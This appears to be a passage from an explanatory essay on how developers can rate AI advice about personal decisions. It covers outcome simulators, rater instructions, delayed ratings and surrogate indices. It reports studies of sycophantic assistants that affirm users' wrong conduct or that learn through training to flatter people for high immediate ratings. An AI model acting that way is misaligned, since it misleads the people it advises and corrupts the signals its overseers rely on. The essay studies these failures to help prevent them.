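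A developer doesn't need to predict each user's future correctly. If quitting works out for 40% of people in the user's position, a simulator could show raters the odds by generating ten futures, four good and six bad. If raters saw only one, outcome bias might lead them to judge the answer by a single lucky or unlucky story. But the simulator must get the odds roughly right for both quitting and not quitting. Neither of these studies tested whether a simulator can do this, because they compared predictions with what people actually did, not with what would have happened had they chosen differently.

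A simulator's consistent errors are more harmful than vague predictions because they don't cancel out over thousands of ratings. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 language models to estimate salaries for real American jobs. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.03% for AI-related jobs and by 3.51% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real difference in pay within the matched pairs was under 3%. The models had no web access and did little or no step-by-step reasoning, so a better-equipped simulator might make smaller errors.

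If raters compared an answer that recommends retraining in machine learning with one that recommends staying put, a simulator with this bias would favor the first answer every time, regardless of what else the answers contained. Or suppose quitting scores 1 if it works out and −1 if it doesn't, while staying scores 0. If quitting works out for 40% of users, its expected score is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. A simulator that puts the chance at 60% raises the expected score to 0.2, and the assistant learns to encourage everyone in that position to quit.

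The simulation also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps after the present one. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the scores at each step lie between r_min and r_max, the difference between two assistants' scores over those steps is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

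One step is enough to learn whether a television has 8K resolution. For a career, suppose each step is a month and γ is 0.9. After a 12-month simulation, the part the rater can't see could account for up to 25% of the largest possible difference. After 24 months, it could account for up to 7%. If later months count for more, as they probably should in a career decision, the simulation has to run longer. The formula omits simulation errors, which are likely to grow with every month.

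Hiding the answer from the simulator is also harder when the advice is open-ended. The result of buying a television depends on which one the user buys, but the result of quitting a job depends on how the user goes about it, such as whether they first save six months of expenses, as answer B might lead them to do. A developer could have one model read the answer and predict what the user would do, then give only the list of actions to a second model, which would simulate the outcome without seeing the answer's confident tone.

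*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't make this separation. In its method, a language model predicts how an assistant's advice might affect society by writing chains of possible events and describing how different groups of people would fare. The assistant then revises its answer. On tests of harmful requests, GPT-4o, acting as judge, usually chose the revised answers over those from other methods, but no users judged the answers by their results. Causal inconsistencies made up 71.6% of the errors that Sun and colleagues found in the chains.

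They also tested the method on a version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal with the names and dates removed, and it predicted an investigation and a public outcry. The model may still have recognized such a famous case, so this is weak evidence that it can predict new ones.

### Simulating other people

Advice about relationships adds another difficulty, because the result depends on how someone else reacts. If a user asks how to apologize to a friend, the simulator must predict what the user will say and whether the friend will forgive them. Simulated people tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulated users were excessively cooperative and gave uniformly more positive feedback.

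Simulation errors can be largest for the people whose responses are most important to predict. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), the simulated messages were 0.09 too high for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 too high for those who didn't. The real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for the simulated ones.

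In the television example, the honest answer scores 0 because the user leaves. Chen's simulated customers almost never bought when the real ones didn't, so a simulated user might also leave in the end. But it would spend longer considering the purchase than a real user, and would make sales pressure look more effective than it is. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because it then also understated the interest of eventual buyers.

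Simulators differ in how closely they match real users. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real users object more when an assistant challenges a view they have stated. One GPT-based simulator changed its behavior far less than real users did, while another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came closer. A developer should therefore compare a simulator with real users before training on it, especially if it will be used to simulate how people respond to unwelcome advice.

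The mix of simulated users matters as well. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, including "validation-seekers" who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. For every extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the chatbot became 3 to 4 points more likely to clear people the readers had blamed. When validation-seekers made up a quarter or half of the simulated users, the rate at which it cleared them rose by 13 points for people who made no particular request and by 11 points for people who asked to be told if they were wrong. The rate didn't change when training included no validation-seekers.

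These simulated users gave immediate feedback, and simulating what happened after the conversation might have corrected some of it. A user who blames a friend for everything and then loses the friendship would have reason to lower the rating. But if simulated friends are too forgiving, as simulated customers are too patient, the friendship would survive in the simulation and the bad advice would keep its high rating.

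### Choosing the outcome and checking the simulator

A developer also has to choose which outcome to simulate. If the simulator predicts only how much people will use the product, simulating further ahead doesn't bring ratings closer to a user's long-run interests. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommendation system trained on simulated engagement. The system earned more reward inside the simulator than the systems it was compared with, and the paper calls the simulator a useful proxy but "not an oracle". An assistant trained this way to give job advice could score well by keeping the user talking for months about quitting.

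Simulation may be more useful for ruling out bad designs than for providing the reward. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a team used simulated users to compare several reward designs for a mental health assistant. Some designs appeared to make users dwell on their problems and disclose less, so the team didn't try them on vulnerable people. It read the simulated conversations from its preferred design and released only that design. The team warns that its model for scoring conversations may be inaccurate when an assistant behaves in unfamiliar ways. This is a serious problem in training, which keeps producing unfamiliar behavior.

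Developers can check a simulator against real outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to forecast past events using only information available at the forecast date. It notes that a language model judging a prediction from the same information as the predictor can pass on its own biases, whereas a real outcome adds new evidence. A developer could test a career simulator similarly, by giving it only what users had said when they asked about quitting and comparing its predictions with their situation a year later. This would reveal errors such as overestimated salaries for AI jobs. It would not show how the people who quit would have fared if they had stayed, which the simulator must also predict before a rater can compare the two answers.

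## Asking raters to judge as informed advisors

A developer can also tell raters to judge each answer as an informed advisor would, that is, as someone who knows the relevant facts and rates the answer for the user's sake. This doesn't require a simulator. But the advisor could be an expert who checks the facts, a friend who wants the best for the user, or the user as they would be if they knew more, and these advisors can pick different answers.

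### Expert, friend and informed user

For the job question, a developer could ask for an expert's judgment like this:

> Check what each answer says or assumes about jobs, savings and insurance. Which answer is more accurate and leaves out less that matters? Ignore the tone.

A careers adviser could decide from the two texts alone. They would probably pick B, because there is no good reason to believe A's promise that someone with so much energy will be fine. But expertise doesn't settle whether escaping a miserable job is worth a few months without pay.

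A friend would have to take a view on that:

> Imagine that a close friend sent this question. You want their life to go well, even if they won't thank you today. Which answer would you want them to read?

A friend needs to know the user's circumstances, such as their debts, their health and whether they have quit jobs in a temper before. The friend also needs an opinion about what makes a life go well, and the wording doesn't stop them from using their own. One friend would choose B to protect the user's savings, while another, who has watched the user come home in tears for a year, would choose A.

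To judge as the informed user, a rater needs both the facts and the user's values, so the developer has to supply them:

> The user has four months of savings. People in their field usually take six months to find work, and their manager would probably agree to a transfer. The user says time with their children matters most and money worries don't bother them much. Knowing all this, which answer would the user choose?

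Asking raters to judge as informed advisors is the closest of the three to reflective endorsement and to the ideal advisors described by philosophers such as Railton. B looks better here because it mentions a transfer. If the user had written that they would rather be broke than spend another winter in that office, the same facts might favor A.

| Instruction | Facts about the world | Facts about the user | Whose values |
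|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Detailed | Only what the prompt contains | As few as possible |
| Friend | General knowledge | Circumstances and history | The rater's, applied with goodwill |
| Informed user | Whatever could change the choice | Circumstances and priorities | The user's |

Anthropic's 2022 instructions to crowdworkers combined the expert and friend roles.

### What changes when people decide for others

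In research published in 2000, the psychologist Laura Kray found that people advising someone else concentrate more on the most important feature of the options than people choosing for themselves, who spread their attention more evenly. Suppose a rater scores the two answers out of 10 on three features, and financial safety is the most important.

| | Financial safety | Encouragement | Ease of acting on it | Total when choosing for oneself (weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Total when advising (weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
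|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Answer B | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The rater would choose A for themselves and recommend B to someone else, even though their view of each answer's features stays the same. The weights they give those features as an advisor might be better if encouragement is a passing pleasure, but they might be worse because a plan the user finds too discouraging to start won't protect their savings.

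Doctors show a similar split. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel and colleagues (2011) presented American primary care physicians with two treatments for a dangerous illness. One offered a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to say either which treatment they would choose as the patient or which they would recommend. In a colon cancer scenario, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves picked the treatment with the higher death rate, compared with 24.5% of those making a recommendation. In a bird flu scenario, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%.

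Neither choice is a medical error, so the survey can't show whether the doctors chose more wisely for themselves or for patients. Advising someone else may have helped them give less weight to frightening side effects. They may also have feared blame for a patient's death, or felt that a stranger would want the safer option. Whatever the reason, asking contractors which output they would rather receive, as OpenAI's 2022 guideline did, could produce different ratings from asking which one they would recommend.

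Advisors also don't always lean the same way. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports how people judged an intensive cancer treatment with a 1% chance of benefit. Among physicians, 7% would accept it themselves and 3% would recommend it, while 10% of healthy people would accept it and 21% would recommend it. A developer who switched from doctors to lay raters could therefore reverse the effect of asking for a recommendation.

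There is better evidence that distance improves how people reason. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named the effect after the biblical king, who gave others wise advice but managed his own life badly. They had 104 students in relationships imagine that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had cheated. They then asked how much the students had considered other people's perspectives, whether they wanted more information, how important it was to seek a compromise, and how many ways events might unfold. Students who imagined the friend's situation scored about one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of wise reasoning.

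This measure relies mostly on people's reports of their own thinking, and it doesn't test whether their advice would work. Someone whose partner has cheated may also have a good reason not to seek a compromise. But the result is directly relevant to the user who asks about quitting after a row with their manager on Monday evening, because a friend would find it easier to wonder what the manager was thinking.

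Users might gain the same distance while still judging for themselves. In a second study of 120 students, Grossmann and Kross told some of them to think about the infidelity in the third person, using their own names. These students reasoned more wisely than those who used "I", and the gap between reasoning about oneself and about a friend was no longer statistically significant. A third study found similar effects in people aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80. Grossmann and colleagues (2021) later found that training people to reflect on their lives in the third person fostered wiser reasoning. A developer could ask a user named Sam, "Which answer would help Sam more?" An outside rater would have to guess how much Sam minds being poor, which Sam already knows.

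### Reports from people who have been through it

An advisor can also learn from people who have already faced the same decision. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) compared this kind of knowledge with imagination. Twenty-five female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some first saw the man's photo and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, but before the date, each woman also received the other information. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the other woman's report halved the error in the predictions.

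In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if someone judged their personality unfavorably. Some read full descriptions of the personality types. Others learned only how one other student had felt after receiving that judgment, and this reduced their prediction error by 63%.

This suggests giving raters reports from earlier users. Before comparing A and B, a rater could read how several people who asked about quitting were doing a year later, including some who quit and some who stayed. Because the reports would describe real lives, the rater wouldn't have to imagine what an ordinary day is like after the decision.

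How much they help depends on how alike people are. Suppose people's happiness a year after quitting has a standard deviation of σ, and the developer picks n reports at random from people like the user. If the rater predicts the user's happiness from the average report, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

If σ is 2 points out of 10, one report gives a typical error of 2.8 and ten reports give 2.1. More reports can't bring the error below 2, because the user may differ from everyone else. The reports are an improvement if raters' own guesses are usually off by 3 points, but a user who can already predict their own happiness to within 1.5 points should trust their own prediction. Students probably vary less in their enjoyment of a speed date than workers do in how they feel after leaving a career, so the effect could be much smaller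 for the job question.

Raters may also ignore the reports. According to National Geographic, 84% of the women still thought a profile and photo would help them more before a future date. People in the experiments had to rely on the stranger's report because they were given nothing else, whereas a rater also sees two persuasive answers. The developer would also need to choose reports at random from everyone who had asked, to avoid the skewed replies that affect later re-ratings too.

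### When users and outsiders judge AI advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared outsiders' judgments with users' ratings. They took 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of these cases on average.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated its answers about 9% higher, felt more strongly that they had been right (by about a point on a seven-point scale), and were less willing to repair the relationship (by about half a point). An outsider who thought the user should apologize would have rated the sycophantic answers lower than the non-sycophantic ones.

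The comparison is indirect, because the Reddit readers judged people's behavior and never saw the AI's answers. They also read only one side of each dispute. The experiment didn't track whether participants apologized or establish whether they should have. It does show that users can rate an answer more highly for strengthening a judgment that outsiders would question. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic AI also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family, who could actually act as informed advisors.

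Studies in which both groups judge the same answers give more direct evidence. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, sometimes in its default style and sometimes as a friend or a therapist. Lay raters and two clinically trained annotators looked for endorsement, meaning agreement with the poster's account of who or what was to blame. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances that both annotators had marked. They also rated the friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although in the larger set of replies, the friend-style ones endorsed people's views more and offered fewer new ways of seeing the situation.

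That result suggests a risk in the friend instruction. Chi and colleagues were instructing a model, not raters, but the word "friend" may make raters think of someone who takes your side. The wording above adds "even if they won't thank you today" to discourage this.

The trained annotators weren't a firm standard either. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

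$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On endorsement, the two annotators scored only 0.40 on a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. With 60 replies, the true value could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.64. Clinicians also disagree about more urgent matters. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), mental health clinicians gave matching ratings 48% of the time on how well a chatbot detected risk, and 36% of the time on whether it responded appropriately.

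Experts and users can agree about which system is better but disagree about individual conversations. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared a chatbot that led patients through a structured preparation for a doctor's appointment with a simpler one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design judged 67.2% of the structured chatbot's sessions comprehensive, against 50.6% of the simpler one's. Similarly, 73.8% of patients felt prepared after using the structured chatbot, against 57.0% after using the simpler one. Yet across sessions, clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated.

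These findings are compatible. Suppose half the sessions use a better chatbot, which raises both groups' ratings by 0.4 standard deviations, and nothing else connects the ratings. The correlation across sessions would be only about 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested whether correlations exceeded 0.30, so their result does not rule out a weak relationship. A developer choosing between two chatbots might make the same choice using either group's ratings, but a preference model trained on thousands of individual ratings could learn different things depending on which group supplied them.

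Experts aren't reliably harsher than users. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), experts criticized AI health advice more than users did, but in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinical evaluators tended to rate a chatbot's conversations more favorably than patients did. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users preferred AI answers to therapists' answers. The groups may be applying different standards. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, found that patients compared AI with having no information, while physicians compared it with good clinical care. Its patients and physicians rated different material, so the study is more useful for explaining a possible disagreement than for measuring it.

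### Whether either group predicts results

None of these comparisons followed people long enough to show whose ratings better predicted how their lives went. Tan and colleagues invited participants to a follow-up survey after 14 days, but received responses for only 95 of 866 conversations. Education offers better evidence because researchers can test what students have learned.

Students can learn more without reporting greater satisfaction. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found better learning but no detectable change in satisfaction (an estimated 0.11 standard deviations lower, with a plausible range from 0.31 lower to 0.10 higher). But students were rating the course or instructor at the end of term, and some may have liked the AI and disliked the course. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), students rated the helpfulness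 of an AI tutor's feedback itself, and most measures of teaching quality had weak or inconsistent links to those ratings.

Evidence is mixed on whether experts' preferences identify the AI tutors that teach best. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by AI tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Students disputed fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred. But the experts particularly liked Anthropic's models, while four of the five highest average gains among the strongest quarter of students on the quantitative test came from Google's Gemini models. That comparison was exploratory, and the experts judged written plans instead of whole tutoring sessions. Still, developers shouldn't assume that students will learn the most from the plans experts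 prefer.

### The charge of paternalism

Asking advisors to overrule what users like can seem paternalistic, especially when a developer applies the advisors' judgment to millions of people. This objection is strongest against the friend instruction. If most raters think a steady income matters more than adventure, the assistant will learn to talk adventurous users out of quitting their jobs. An expert who corrects a false legal claim for a tenant trying to recover a deposit doesn't impose a view of the good life, because the correction helps the tenant get what they want.

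The informed-user instruction answers much of the charge by making the user's values decisive. It also requires raters to respect the question the user asked. In an experiment on personal questions to AI, Cheng, Lam and colleagues offered participants a list of dilemmas to discuss, including one from someone who had already decided to leave a job and only wondered whether to tell the team now or later. A rater who rewarded an answer for questioning the decision to leave would be replacing the user's concern with their own.

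Users also differ in how much guidance they want. Cheng, Lam and colleagues asked 52 people how AI should respond to such questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned toward help, and six leaned toward being told. These people had just seen a report on their own AI use, which may have affected their answers. One participant said they asked AI to decide for them when they were under stress, and worked things out themselves once life returned to normal. A single rule about respecting autonomy would therefore suit some users badly, and might suit the same user at some times but not others.

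### Raters who don't know the user

A paid rater can't apply values they don't know, and outsiders are poor at inferring what someone thinks or feels from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders labeled the emotions in people's posts, and their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of outsiders judged which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. The members of each pair agreed 47.4% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.19).

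The developer can ask the user for two or three sentences about what matters to them, and for permission to show these to raters. This is much better than a guess, but people don't always know their priorities before they see what a choice involves. For example, a user who says money worries don't bother them may never have had any. When the decision matters a lot, giving the user the facts and letting them rate the answers would be safer.

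### Shared caution and imagined knowledge

Hiring more advisors reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of a bias they share. Suppose career advisors are all too cautious and rate advice to quit a job one point too low, and their individual ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging the ratings of 25 advisors cuts the random error to 2/√25, or 0.4 points, but leaves the one-point bias unchanged, so the average would look precise and still be too low.

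A developer could include people from different professions and people who have quit jobs themselves. Based on the survey by Ubel and colleagues, the developer could also ask some advisors what they would recommend and others what they would choose in the user's position. If the answers differed greatly, the developer should find out why. The advisors might be correcting for their own unusual tastes or avoiding blame.

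Raters may also give the same judgment under different instructions. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect when outsiders rated transcripts, so many supposedly different scores reflected one overall impression. If the same person rates A and B as an expert, then as a friend, then as the informed user, they may give the same verdict three times. A different person should take each role, and the expert should list errors and omissions before giving any score.

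The hardest problem is that telling raters to imagine being informed doesn't inform them. A rater who has never heard of the notice period can't take it into account. Imagining another standpoint can also exaggerate people's reactions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 804 people read a dispute and answer as if they were the person in it. Sycophantic replies raised these people's belief that they were in the right by about two points, twice the effect on people who discussed their own conflicts in the study's live conversations. The disputes and the format also differed, so pretending may not explain the whole gap.

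The instruction should therefore come with the information it refers to. For the job question, raters would get a short sheet with the user's savings, the usual length of a job search and the rules on insurance, along with a few randomly chosen reports from people who quit and people who stayed. Someone has to compile and check the sheet, but a rater given these four kinds of information can advise the user better than one told to imagine knowing every relevant fact.

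## Combining quick ratings with slower judgments

Slower judgments take time and work to collect. Someone has to compile the informed advisor's fact sheet, and a user can't say how a career change turned out until months afterwards. A developer will therefore always have many more immediate ratings than slower judgments, but even a small set of the slower ones can show where the immediate ratings are misleading.

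Suppose an assistant can answer personal questions in an encouraging style, as in the answer that told the user to quit, or in a cautious one. Users give each style 50,000 immediate ratings on a five-point scale. Three months later, 1,000 users of each style rate the same answer again.

| | Immediate ratings (100,000) | Later ratings (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Style A (encouraging) | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Style B (cautious) | 4.0 | 3.8 |

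Adding the later ratings to the pile would change almost nothing. They make up only 2% of the total, so style A would still lead by 4.47 to 4.00. The developer has to decide how much they should count. If later ratings get a share w of the weight and immediate ratings get the rest, the scores are

$$A = 4.5 - 1.5w \qquad\qquad B = 4.0 - 0.2w$$

The ranking flips when w passes 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. For advice about a job, the later rating probably deserves nearly all the weight. For a bedtime story, the immediate rating might deserve more.

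### Getting more from a small sample

The 2,000 later ratings are enough to choose between these two styles. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 0.8 gap has a margin of error of only about 0.1. The immediate ratings become useful when the developer wants to detect smaller differences, such as those between two versions of style B.

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compares seven ways to estimate a long-term effect when only some of the long-term results have arrived. The method Chen recommends as the default is closely related to one that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. In its simplest form, it starts with the later ratings and adjusts for luck in who ended up in the small sample:

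$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y}_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(\bar{S}_{\text{all}} - \bar{S}_{\text{small}})$$

Y is the later rating, S is the immediate one, and λ is how much Y tends to rise with each extra point of S. Suppose the small sample for style A happened to include people who were easier to please, and their ratings averaged 4.6 at first and 3.06 later. If λ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 3.06 + 0.6 × (4.5 − 4.6) = 3.00.

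The gain in precision is modest. If the correlation between immediate and later ratings is 0.6, the 50,000 immediate ratings of style A add about as much precision as 550 extra later ratings would. If the correlation is 0.3, they add about as much as 100 would.

### Predicting later ratings before they arrive

This correction requires some later ratings of the model, which a developer who has to choose between two new models next week doesn't have. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as a working paper in 2019) describes a method for this situation. The method uses older data that contain both early signals and later results to learn how the signals predict the results. It then predicts a later result, called the surrogate index, for each person in a new experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

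The economists tested the method on a job training program for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the full period. With only the first six quarters of data from Riverside, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect on employment would last gave 11.7 points. An index built from the first quarter alone gave 1.1 points with a small standard error, so very early signals can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

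The method's main assumption is called surrogacy. If Y is the later rating, S the early signals, X the user's background and W the model that wrote the answer, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X, W] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X]$$

This approach assumes that once the developer knows the early signals and the user's background, knowing which model wrote the answer doesn't help predict the later rating. It also assumes that the new experiment assigns people to models fairly, which randomization ensures, and that early signals predict later ratings in the new group as they did in the old one.

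Surrogacy fails for styles A and B. Suppose that with older models, each extra point of immediate rating went with 0.6 extra points later. The index would then predict that style A will finish 0.3 points ahead of style B, but it finishes 0.8 behind. The index makes this error because it predicts the same later rating from a 5 given for flattery as from a 5 given for a sound plan.

Adding other early signals to quick ratings can help predict slower judgments. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisers who use clicks to predict purchases. The prediction works when the ads are informative but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. For an AI assistant, a developer could add an expert's fact-check or a record of whether the user came back with a complaint.

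The early signals and the later result can also share a cause. Cheerful users might give high ratings on both occasions, whatever answer they receive. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring this kind of confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. Ignoring it can even hide a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

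### Why training against the prediction can break it

A developer choosing between two finished models uses the index for a single comparison. Training demands much more of the index, because the algorithm tries huge numbers of answers and reinforces those with the highest predicted later ratings. Some of these answers will be good, but others will raise the early signals without helping the user. The early signals had predicted later ratings because people mostly gave high initial ratings to advice that worked. Once the assistant learns other ways to earn high initial ratings, that relationship weakens, but the index still predicts high later ratings.

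Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report a similar example from a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. A company might find that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement on day 60 as it had before. The workshop concluded that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. A developer who trains against one should therefore collect later ratings of each new model and hold some out of training as a check.

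Statistical tests may fail to detect errors in a surrogate index. Chen applied one to an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The index was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer 7% of the time. A test designed to detect such problems did so in 11% of runs. Chen recommends using the index only as a secondary check when some real long-term results are available.

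Indexes have done better in ordinary product decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions from 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusion as the results at 63 days about 95% of the time. But high agreement is easier to reach if most tests find no clear effect, and the index missed at least a fifth of the changes that the later results would have supported launching. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index soon matched the effect on 18-month revenue, whereas choosing a policy to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the status quo. These results are encouraging, but neither study trained a system that could invent new ways to please people.

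### Correcting for who replied

So far, the example has treated the 2,000 later ratings as a random sample. In practice, people who liked an answer may be more willing to reply. Suppose half of style A's users first gave it a 5 and half gave it a 4, but 800 of the 1,000 replies come from people who gave it a 5.

| First rating | Share of users | Share of replies | Average later rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
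| 5 | 50% | 80% | 3.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 2.4 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |

The plain average of the replies is 3.36, which is too high. Weighting each reply by its group's share of users divided by the group's share of replies brings the average back to 3.0. Weighting also makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the 1,000 weighted replies are only about as informative as 640 from a random sample.

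Weighting assumes that, among people who gave the same first rating, those who replied are like those who didn't. If people whose plans failed tend to ignore the survey, the replies might average 4.5 among those who first gave a 5 and 3.3 among those who first gave a 4. The weighted average for style A would then be 3.9, wrongly placing it above style B at 3.8, and the developer couldn't detect the mistake from its data.

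Some people have no later rating to give. Chen points out that only people who bought something can be satisfied with their purchase, and that a marketing campaign changes who buys. The same problem would arise if a developer asked people how they liked their new jobs. Style A would persuade more people to quit, including some with poor prospects, so the people answering would differ between the two styles. Weighting for non-response can't fix this. The developer should ask a question that applies to everyone, whether they quit or stayed, such as how satisfied they are with their working life.

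### What recommendation platforms have learned

Social media companies have asked users more reflective questions for years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the platforms asked users about specific items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?", and trained models to predict how other users would answer. Some platforms also ask users about their last session when they return, which is like a re-rating after a short delay.

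These surveys usually go to a random sample of users, so a few very active people don't dominate them as they can dominate likes and comments. But the predictions can be weak, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. Several participants also had trouble getting answers below 4 on five-point scales. To spread the answers out, YouTube has worded its choices to range from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding."

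Cunningham and colleagues collected some measured effects:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts (2020) | Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test |
| Facebook used signals such as people closing a post to predict dislike (2022) | The "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3% |
| Facebook ranked posts for "meaningful social interactions" (2018) | The number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%, with no difference in general well-being |
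| Instagram hid the number of likes | Reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, with no effect on general well-being |

Only the first of these changes tested a reflective question as a ranking signal. The others show how hard it is to improve broad outcomes such as well-being, even when a company changes what millions of people see. Ranking changes typically moved measures of these outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with people continuing to use the service, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

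Long experiments at these companies also show when early results are misleading. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that such reversals are rare, but said they are more common when a change affects the quality of content. For example, Facebook removed several quality filters for a random group of users. Removing the filters against clickbait and low-quality advertising sites had the largest effects. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower than the comparison group's after three weeks, but higher after three months.

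Making an assistant more flattering also changes the quality of what people see, so the general rarity of reversals is little reassurance to developers. Still, these experiments measured activity, and a user may be better off spending less time with an assistant.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies have published little about how they use later judgments. When OpenAI promised in 2025 to give long-term satisfaction more weight, it didn't explain what it measures, how long it waits or how much the results count. OpenAI didn't explain this in its August 2025 post either. It did report there that more than 90 physicians helped write criteria for judging long conversations, but this is expert review rather than a follow-up with users.

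Most of the training signals OpenAI has named are quick ones. At its 2025 launch, GPT-5 used a separate program to decide which model handled each question. OpenAI trained this program on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them and 25% of those about relationships. The company then created artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back against Claude. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. In difficult tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement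 came from the new training data.

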